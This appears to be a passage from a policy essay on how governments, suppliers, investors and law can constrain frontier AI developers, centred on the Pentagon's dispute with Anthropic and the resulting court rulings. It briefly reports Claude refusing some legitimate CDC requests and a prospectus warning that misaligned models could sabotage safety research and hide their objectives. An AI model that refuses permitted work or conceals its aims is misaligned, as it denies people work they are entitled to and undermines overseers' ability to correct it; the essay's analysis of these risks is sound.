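The European Union bought Covid-19 vaccines jointly for all its members from 2020. Member governments could not insist on everything they wanted, because the whole world needed vaccines, and they agreed to compensate the manufacturers for some legal claims over side effects. Galbraith would have expected buyers to have less leverage in a seller's market, and governments buying AI together might face such a market if computing power is scarce.

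### Legal limits on the conditions

Federal law limits the conditions that American states can attach to their spending. In 1996, Massachusetts passed a law that restricted its purchases from companies doing business in Burma. Congress imposed its own sanctions a few months later and let the president decide how to adjust them. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down the state's law because it interfered with the federal policy. If Congress passed a law on frontier AI, courts could strike down a state's purchasing conditions for the same reason. These conditions may be less likely to be overridden than other state rules, though. When President Trump called in December 2025 for a federal law to override state AI laws, he said it should exempt states' own purchasing.

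The courts also ask whether a state is acting as a customer. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled against Wisconsin's refusal to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, because the state was punishing them for their general conduct, which was a matter for federal law. In 1993 the Court allowed a public authority in Massachusetts to require a union agreement for the clean-up of Boston Harbor, because the requirement applied only to the authority's own project.

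The federal government has more freedom, but it also has limits. In 2021 President Biden ordered federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19. He relied on the same 1949 Act that had let GSA set standards for cars, and several courts blocked the order because they thought he was using contracts to make public health policy. European law similarly requires purchasing conditions to be linked to what the public body is buying.

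A government that buys a model can, with fairly little legal risk, require tests of that model, reports of its failures and protection for its weights. A requirement to stop training future models would be much harder to defend in court, because the government would be trying to control products it had not agreed to buy.

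## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use

A government that buys AI may want fewer safety commitments from a developer. In early 2026 the American military demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on military use of Claude. When Anthropic refused, the government did much more than cancel an order.

### What each side wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026 their terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision. The fullest account of what followed is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge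 Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic. She relied heavily on sworn statements by Anthropic's staff, but the government did not dispute most of the facts in them.

The Pentagon did not object to the two limits at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, ordered his staff to put similar wording into every AI contract. Under such a term, the developer cannot restrict the military's use of a model beyond what the law already requires.

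Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records, too many for its staff to read, and use a model to read them all. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough and its mistakes could be terrible.

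The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say over military use. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that his concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the military. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, feared that Claude might stop working during an operation. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

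Michael was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor used Claude in a military operation. According to media reports cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

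The government had one example of Claude's restrictions interfering with legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice. However, a refusal that is only an annoyance in scientific work could be dangerous in a war.

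### The ultimatum

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger national security, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the label would treat Anthropic as a threat to national security, while the Act would treat it as essential.

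Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon was asking for. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk label. He also ordered that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic replied that no intimidation or punishment would change its position and that it would sue.

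The Pentagon sent the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's memo of two days earlier, which called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat.

By then OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. At least five companies (OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon) were willing to supply the military on terms close to those Anthropic had refused.

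### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic under two laws. A 2010 law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. A 2018 law on the security of government purchasing defines risk more broadly, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review decisions made under it. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, which it did on 9 March.

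Lin issued an injunction in San Francisco on 26 March that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order to contractors and the label under the 2010 law. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other label while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and thought it would be worse for a court to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

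Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the 2010 law, which covers covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract. The government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. Anthropic cannot reach a model once it runs on military systems, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The remaining fear was that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version, and Lin found no evidence that it would.

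A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and its contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). He was presumably relying on the 2018 law, which Lin's ruling did not cover. The commerce secretary's remarks about Anthropic, however, had suggested a different position, according to Curi's *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (2026).

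On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the label under the 2018 law by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product to deny its use, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that motives do not matter. Anthropic could not alter the version of Claude already in use, but it shapes each new version through training, and the military could not keep using an old version forever. This reasoning would apply to every frontier developer, since they all train their models, but Anthropic differed from the others in having refused a contract term.

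The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law but disagreed with her about free speech. In its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a term the Pentagon considered essential, not for its opinions about AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she concluded that "manipulate" means deceiving the government, whereas Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly.

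Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, so the September ruling stands for now.

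### What a customer can do and what only a state can do

The government used or threatened five kinds of power, and a private company could have used only some of them.

| Power | Could a private customer do this? | Position after the rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Stop buying Claude | Yes | Allowed |
| Keep Claude out of military systems, including contractors' work on them | Yes, for its own projects | In force under the 2018 law |
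| Order all federal agencies to stop using Claude | Only for its own divisions | Blocked by Lin |
| Forbid military contractors any dealings with Anthropic | It could ask, but rarely insist | Blocked by Lin |
| Force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits | No | Threatened but not used |

The contract alone gave the Pentagon little leverage. Spread evenly over two years, $200 million is $25 million a quarter. That is less than 2% of Anthropic's revenue even in the third quarter of 2025, before most of the company's growth.

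Hegseth's order to contractors was far more dangerous to Anthropic. Nvidia sells to the military and also supplies the chips that Anthropic needs to survive, as Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out. If Nvidia had obeyed the order literally, it would have stopped supplying Anthropic. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent computing power to Anthropic, also work for the military. A large private customer might ask its suppliers to avoid a company it disliked, but it could not credibly threaten so much of the economy at once.

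The government eventually admitted that no law authorised this order. Anthropic had told its customers in March that the label applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. But contractors still could not safely ignore Hegseth's order. Lin noted that the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly giving future contracts to other companies. Several law firms told clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

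She treated the government's measures as an exercise of state power rather than of a customer's rights, much as the Supreme Court had treated Wisconsin's purchasing ban in 1986. The D.C. Circuit did not have to consider the order to contractors or the government-wide ban, because its case concerned only the label under the 2018 law.

### The cost to Anthropic and to the Pentagon

More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

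That estimate forecast what would happen if the courts allowed everything. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report, includes the company's claim that the label had already cost it billions. The available figures do not confirm this. Anthropic's revenue kept growing fast, and investors bought its shares in November while the D.C. Circuit's ruling still stood against it. Its revenue might have grown faster without the dispute, but a loss of $3 billion, for example, would equal only about 16 days' revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic also gained consumers who admired its refusal.

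Government lawyers told Lin that this growth proved the label had done little harm. She gave the argument little weight, because her injunction had suspended most of the measures after only four weeks. For the same reason, Anthropic's survival is weak evidence that a developer can defy a government by itself. It had a court on its side for most of the year, and a developer in a country without independent courts would have been in much more danger.

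The Pentagon's losses are harder to quantify. It gave up a model that Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities". In March its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and trade associations told Lin that contractors were having to rebuild products that relied on Claude. But several rivals were available, and the government could accept some disruption to show other suppliers that it would not negotiate over the term.

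The government did not fully cut ties with Anthropic. In April, Anthropic briefed officials at several agencies on Claude Mythos Preview, its model with unusual hacking skills, and Amodei held talks at the White House about working together on it. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using the model. If those reports were right, the government's threat to stop using Anthropic's models was less credible than Trump's announcement suggested, at least for a model with no close substitute.

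### The argument that elected officials should decide

Trump and Hegseth said that the president and the people he appoints should decide how the military fights, not "unelected tech executives". Even for someone who dislikes how they made it, this is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Anthropic's limits might appeal to people who fear surveillance, but another developer could forbid the military to use its model to defend an ally. If all three leading developers adopted the same limit, it would become a national defence rule that no legislature had passed.

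Thayer (2026) makes a narrower version of the case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position. He accepts that companies may criticise the government and decline to work for it. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses.

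Anthropic agreed that military decisions belong to the government. It refused to sell its product for two purposes, and the Pentagon could buy from another developer for those purposes. A company that refuses to make landmines doesn't decide whether the army uses them, as long as another company will make them. Anthropic would have had something closer to a veto if no other developer had accepted the Pentagon's terms, or if Claude had been so much better than its rivals that the military could not do without it.

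The word "lawful" also leaves a lot undecided. If Amodei is right that surveillance law is out of date, an "all lawful uses" term allows surveillance that earlier legislators did not foresee and so did not ban, and the Pentagon's own lawyers would often be the first to interpret the term. Hegseth could answer that Congress, not a company, should update the law. That is a good long-run argument against private limits, but it does not help people whom the military might watch before Congress acts.

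The democratic argument justifies the Pentagon in insisting on its term and in buying from companies that accept it. It is a much weaker defence of the order to contractors, because that order was meant to stop private companies from using Claude for work unrelated to the military, and no elected legislature had given Hegseth that power.

### What the limits protected

Anthropic kept its two limits, but that does not necessarily make anyone safer from surveillance or autonomous weapons, because the military can try a competitor's model for lawful uses that Anthropic forbids. Competitors' terms differ, though, and OpenAI promised to tighten its own after the protests against it. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have protected some people indirectly, by making surveillance an embarrassing subject for OpenAI. It did not stop Google from agreeing to "any lawful purpose" two months later.

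Even while the military was using Claude under Anthropic's terms, the company could not check whether the military was obeying them. Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude to do. The limits existed only in the contract, and the version the military used had no safeguard that would let the company intervene. A developer that limits how its model is used has to trust the customer to comply, and when the customer is an army with secret networks, outsiders have almost no chance of detecting a violation.

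Henderson warned in her dissent that whichever company replaces Anthropic will face the same choice between accepting Hegseth's demands and risking the label. Many developers would find it harder to refuse than Anthropic did. Suppose a developer takes in $500 million a year, $300 million of it from companies that work for the military. If the label cost it 50% to 100% of those sales, as Anthropic predicted for its own sales to such clients, it would lose 30% to 60% of its total revenue. It would probably accept the Pentagon's terms or never adopt limits on military use.

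A government may have good reasons to protect its voters from AI, but the officials who buy AI for its military are mainly responsible for winning wars, and they can see a limit that protects the public as a defect in the product. When they care about safety, they mostly want models that work reliably and don't leak secrets.

If the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law survives, a different defence secretary might instead use the same label against a developer that leaves its model weights easy to steal, since a thief or a foreign agent could use them to look for ways to disrupt military systems. The developer would then have a strong reason to improve its security everywhere, including for customers who never asked for it.

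## The case for investors and suppliers of computing power

A small number of companies supply most of the money and computing power that frontier developers need. Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 prospectus that its models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (reported in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The Pentagon could replace Claude with another model, but no developer can train a model without chips. A condition in a loan or a chip lease could therefore bind a developer more tightly than one in a customer's software contract.

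SpaceXAI perhaps has the most power of any supplier. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity has been delivered. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in an average month of the second quarter. From early 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic normally buys computing power 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Anthropic would therefore struggle to replace SpaceXAI in three months.

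A condition set further up the supply chain could reach every leading developer at once. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design. If TSMC refused to make chips for use by any developer that denied access to outside evaluators, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would all face the same demand, and none of them would fall behind the others by agreeing.

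Large investors also have a financial reason to care about third-party harm. Suppose a pension fund has $2 billion in Anthropic and $98 billion in the rest of the economy. If a halt to development lowered Anthropic's value by 20%, the fund would lose $400 million. But suppose the halt also cut by one percentage point the chance of a disaster that would halve the value of the fund's other investments. That would save the fund an expected $490 million, so it should support the halt, even though an investor who owned only Anthropic shares might oppose it.

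### What banks and shareholders have achieved elsewhere

In 2003 ten banks adopted the Equator Principles, a set of environmental and social conditions for lending to large projects such as dams and mines. A borrower must assess the harm its project could do and consult the people it would affect. For the riskiest projects, the bank writes the promised safeguards into the loan agreement, and an independent expert monitors them. More than a hundred banks eventually joined, which made it harder for a borrower to find a lender with weaker conditions.

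The Principles did not stop most of the banks behind the Dakota Access oil pipeline from lending to it, although the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe objected that the pipeline threatened their water. For projects in rich countries, the rules then treated compliance with national law as largely sufficient. The banks' association later tightened the rules, but membership was voluntary, and four of the largest American banks left in 2024. A bank also has most of its power before it pays out the loan, because afterwards it needs the project to succeed in order to get its money back.

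In 2021, Engine No. 1, a hedge fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, persuaded much larger investors to elect three of its candidates to the oil company's twelve-member board, against management's wishes. The fund argued that Exxon was wasting shareholders' money by failing to prepare for a world that uses less oil. Exxon later set a target of net-zero emissions from its own operations, but in 2023 it also agreed to buy a large shale oil producer for about $60 billion. The investors changed the board more than the business, and they could elect the new directors only because Exxon's shares carry equal votes.

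### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic (2026) announced that its public offering in November raised about $91.6 billion before fees. This was more than first reported because the banks running the offering used an option to buy extra shares. Anthropic sold another $26 billion of shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and TSMC.

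Anthropic has promised to spend far more than this on computing. Parekh and Mowshowitz both put the total at roughly $800 billion, while Forlini counts $542–567 billion. Global Data Center Hub explains that the figures differ because the measures in the prospectus overlap and Anthropic left the total blank. Some of the money is estimated or falls under contracts that Anthropic can cancel. The table gives the largest named commitments, with the minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft taken from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

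| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to spend | The supplier's other ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion on five-year chip leases | Lender and shareholder |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Shareholder, customer and competitor |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, less if either side cancels | Competitor |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Shareholder, lender, customer and competitor |
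| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Shareholder, customer and competitor |

Some of these suppliers already attach conditions to their money. Zinner reports that Google will provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets revenue targets and conditions in certain computing contracts. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Broadcom will lend up to $42 billion, but only to cover the rent on its own chips (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

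These conditions reward growth. If Anthropic halted development and its revenue fell below the targets, Google could defer its funding just when Anthropic needed it. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell how long it could halt development before missing them.

The same kinds of terms could support safety. Broadcom charges 9% interest on notes issued in normal conditions and 13% on those issued during the contract's "Breach Period". A lender could charge four percentage points more whenever a developer had refused to admit the lender's evaluators. On $10 billion of debt, that would cost the developer $400 million a year, probably far more than hosting the evaluators would.

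### Why suppliers have less power than the sums suggest

A supplier has the most leverage before it signs. Zinner reports that Anthropic can end its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. If Amazon stopped supplying Anthropic over a safety demand that was not in the contract, it would probably commit such a breach. Anthropic could then end the agreement, and Amazon would lose whatever remained of its $110 billion.

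But Anthropic keeps needing more computing power. It added about $245 billion of new minimum obligations after June, according to Global Data Center Hub, and each new contract gave a supplier a chance to ask for conditions. If several suppliers asked for the same condition, Anthropic would find it hard to refuse. A single supplier has less power, because Anthropic can run its models on four families of chips and is starting to lease its own data centres.

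Suppliers also profit when developers grow. Fortune (2026) estimated that Google owned roughly 14% of Anthropic in June, a stake worth about $135 billion. If a halt lowered Anthropic's value by 20%, Google's stake would lose about $27 billion in value, and Google might also sell Anthropic less computing power.

SpaceXAI has a lot of leverage over Anthropic. It could probably rent its chips to someone else or use them for its own models, so Anthropic would take a threat to cancel seriously. SpaceXAI could also act alone. But it competes with Anthropic, and it might prefer a higher price, or Anthropic's customers, to a safety commitment. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", Forlini reports. A safety demand from such a supplier would be more convincing if an independent evaluator decided whether Anthropic had met it, and if the supplier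 accepted the same rule for its own models.

Microsoft has been in a better position than most to make demands of a developer. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that close to half of the $34 billion OpenAI reportedly spent in 2025 went to Microsoft, which was also one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. The two companies had set up a joint safety board to review major new models before release. But Microsoft wanted to try the product, so in late 2022 it tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's review. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made this public in 2024, and Microsoft eventually confirmed it.

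### Who can outvote whom

Shareholders could not repeat the ExxonMobil campaign at Anthropic. The company's seven founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Everyone who bought shares in November shares the remaining 49.9% with the founders, who own some of those shares. Most of the shares that Amazon and Google hold carry no votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the extra votes were meant to protect the founders from outside shareholders.

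This protection could help safety, because most shareholders want the company to make money. A fund manager whose bonus depends on this year's returns may dislike a six-month halt even if her clients would benefit from it. Founders who cannot be outvoted can ignore her, but they can also ignore a pension fund that wants more caution, and outside shareholders cannot make them keep a safety commitment.

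Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a more promising kind of power. Its one share lets its trustees elect a majority of the board, and a board can dismiss a chief executive or refuse to release a model. The trustees choose their own successors. Because the share has no financial value, the Trust has less reason than an ordinary investor to trade safety for money.

The Trust has not always used all its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 the Trust could fill four of the board's seven seats but had left one empty. The Trust had chosen three directors and shareholders had chosen three, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The four trustees at the time were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look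 like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

The Trust can also lose its power. Fortune (2026) reported that, as of June, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end it. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as now letting the founders and employees together overrule it. According to Rijo, employees have their own class of voting shares, which they lose if they join a competitor. If most employees sided with the founders against the Trust, as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against his board in 2023, the trustees would probably lose. The Trust could therefore restrain a chief executive whose staff had doubts about him, but perhaps not one who was popular with them.

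Investors face similar obstacles at OpenAI and Google. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board under an arrangement that the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted in October 2025. Google belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. OpenAI's investors could still withhold funding, which the company needs because it loses so much money. Parekh expects OpenAI to sell shares to the public next year, which would give investors a good opportunity to ask for safety commitments, though they might press to weaken safeguards instead. A critic quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if, should OpenAI's structure make the shares hard to sell, the company asked the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement.

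### What a listed company must tell investors

Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that some people inside the company share this concern. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company also warned that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could undermine its code and safety research, because Claude writes a growing share of the code and does some of the research. It added that newer models have become better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

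None of this frightened investors much. The shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, CBS News reports. Buyers may have thought the warnings were exaggerated, or that buying a different company's shares would neither reduce the danger nor protect them if AI destroyed the world.

Securities law requires companies to disclose risks to their shareholders, but not every risk to other people. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, wants Anthropic to publish a second statement about the harm its products could do to everyone else. As a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a wider public purpose, Anthropic already has to report periodically on how it serves the people it affects. Chakravorti complains that these reports describe effort rather than results.

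Listing its shares gives Anthropic some new duties. American rules require a listed company to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. A theft of Claude's weights would probably qualify, but an attack by Claude on somebody else's computers might not if the likely cost to Anthropic was small.

Shareholders can sue a company that misleads them. If Anthropic told investors that it tested whether every model could help with biological weapons and then skipped the tests, it could owe them damages when the truth came out and the share price fell. This makes a published promise more expensive to break, but it also gives lawyers a reason to keep promises vague and warnings broad. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic told investors its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

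Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to oversee safety. After two Boeing 737 Max crashes killed 346 people, a Delaware judge let such a case proceed in 2021. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The company also agreed to appoint a director with safety experience and an ombudsman to hear employees' concerns. Outsiders might want similar reforms at an AI developer, but Boeing's shareholders won them only after the crashes.

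Delaware law gives shareholders another way to act before a disaster. Shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over its duty to balance profit and public benefit if they hold 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A small charity could afford that stake in Anthropic. It would probably lose, because courts accept almost any informed and rational decision by directors who have no personal interest in it, but if the case were not dismissed early, Anthropic could be forced to hand over internal documents. Even people harmed by an attack that Claude had assisted could not bring this claim without first buying the shares.

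## The case that only law can bind competing developers

Customers, employees and other private groups have mostly won promises that developers can keep with little sacrifice. In November 2026 a Google executive told staff in Britain that the company would not hold former staff to the lifelong ban on criticism in Google DeepMind's contracts, but Google kept its Pentagon contract. OpenAI amended its military agreement but did not give it up. Sceptics can attribute this to competition rather than bad bargaining. Letting former staff speak does a developer about the same harm whatever its competitors do. Delaying a model does it far more harm if they carry on, because its customers and researchers can move to whoever has the better one. A group that can win free speech for former staff may therefore be far too weak to win a delay, and sceptics conclude that only a government can make every developer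 wait.

### A game between two developers

Suppose developers A and B are each about to train a more dangerous model. Each can go ahead or delay for six months to work on safeguards. The table shows made-up figures for their profits over the next two years, in billions of dollars. The figures account for a disaster's cost to the developers but not to anyone else.

| | B delays | B continues |
|---|---|---|
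| A delays | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 1, B earns 10 |
| A continues | A earns 10, B earns 1 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

If B delays, A earns $8 billion by delaying and $10 billion by continuing, because continuing lets it take some of B's customers. If B continues, A earns $6 billion by continuing and only $1 billion by delaying. So A continues whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each earns $6 billion, although each would have earned $8 billion if both had delayed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

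Suppose a large customer of A threatens to leave unless A delays. B faces no such threat and will continue, so A will delay only if losing the customer would cost it more than $5 billion. Few customers are worth that much. Even if this one were, B would release its dangerous model on schedule.

A government that can fine both developers needs a much smaller penalty. With a fine of $3 billion, a developer that continues while the other delays earns $7 billion, less than the $8 billion it would earn by delaying too. Any fine above $2 billion makes delaying more profitable for a developer that expects the other to delay. A developer that expects its competitor to continue would still rather continue and pay the fine, unless the fine is above $5 billion. If both delay, neither pays the fine and each earns $2 billion more than if both had continued, so they may ask for such a law themselves.

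An outside enforcer has to deal with both developers, but it doesn't have to be a government. TSMC, which makes chips for all the leading developers, could impose the same penalty as a government. So anyone who argues that only law can bind developers must also argue that no private company in TSMC's position would want to impose it. That is plausible, since TSMC sells more chips when developers race.

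### Rivals that the penalty does not reach

A developer that delays may also lose business to companies that copy the leaders cheaply. Many of these companies are Chinese and give their models away. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that training the world's best model is enormously expensive but matching it six months later is cheap. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months.

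Suppose such a company takes $3 billion of profit from any developer that delays for six months. A and B would now earn $5 billion each by delaying together, less than the $6 billion they earn by racing. The fine needed to keep both of them waiting rises from just over $2 billion to just over $5 billion, and they would probably lobby against it. Such a competitor is a problem for the sceptics too, because an American law can't fine a Chinese developer for what it trains in China. The government could restrict that developer's sales in America or its supply of chips, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

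Rich developers with secure profits and loyal customers would lose less by delaying for safety, even alone, but they would still have to choose to delay. Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power may be good for AI because it rewards innovation. A leading developer can earn high profits for a few months before imitators catch up, which encourages it to invest in the next advance. They sympathise with people who want to slow AI down to reduce the risk of extinction, but set that question aside as "orthogonal" to market power. Their argument may even count against expecting market power to make developers safer, because the profits reward the developer that gets ahead.

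### How competition has shaped developers' promises

Developers have made their safety commitments depend on what their competitors do. In February 2025 Google DeepMind said its use of its safety protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable protection, though it promised to disclose the change publicly. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

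Dario Amodei makes the same distinction between steps a company can take alone and steps that competitors must take too. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, whatever other companies did. He wrote that the next step, limiting the rate of progress, "requires industry-wide coordination". The sceptics would predict this, since slowing down would put a company at a much greater competitive disadvantage than admitting evaluators would.

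Anthropic was meanwhile developing AI about twice as fast in November as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company reported how much of its AI research AI now does, and said it would expect those figures to shift if developers coordinated.

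Competition also limits what outside evaluators can tell the public. The evaluator METR, which estimated Anthropic's speed, explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers go faster.

But Anthropic has sometimes made large sacrifices alone. It refused the Pentagon's terms, and in November it delayed training its next model. Amodei thinks competition can even spread good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which Anthropic practices attracted them, and that those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but suspects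 that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also points out that by racing towards more powerful AI, Anthropic encourages others to do the same.

In the example, A would delay alone if doing so attracted researchers worth more than $5 billion. A six-month halt probably wouldn't attract enough talent to cover its cost, but cheaper measures plausibly could. According to Amodei, soon after Anthropic agreed to admit evaluators, an accord between the White House and several AI companies called for similar steps across the industry. The sceptics are probably right about halts, but they are wrong if they think competition defeats every promise that costs money.

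OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something between acting alone and making an agreement. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each developer would adopt the same "common limits" and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes the idea but says that loss has drawbacks as a limit. One is that it doesn't reflect the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable.

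### What competition law allows

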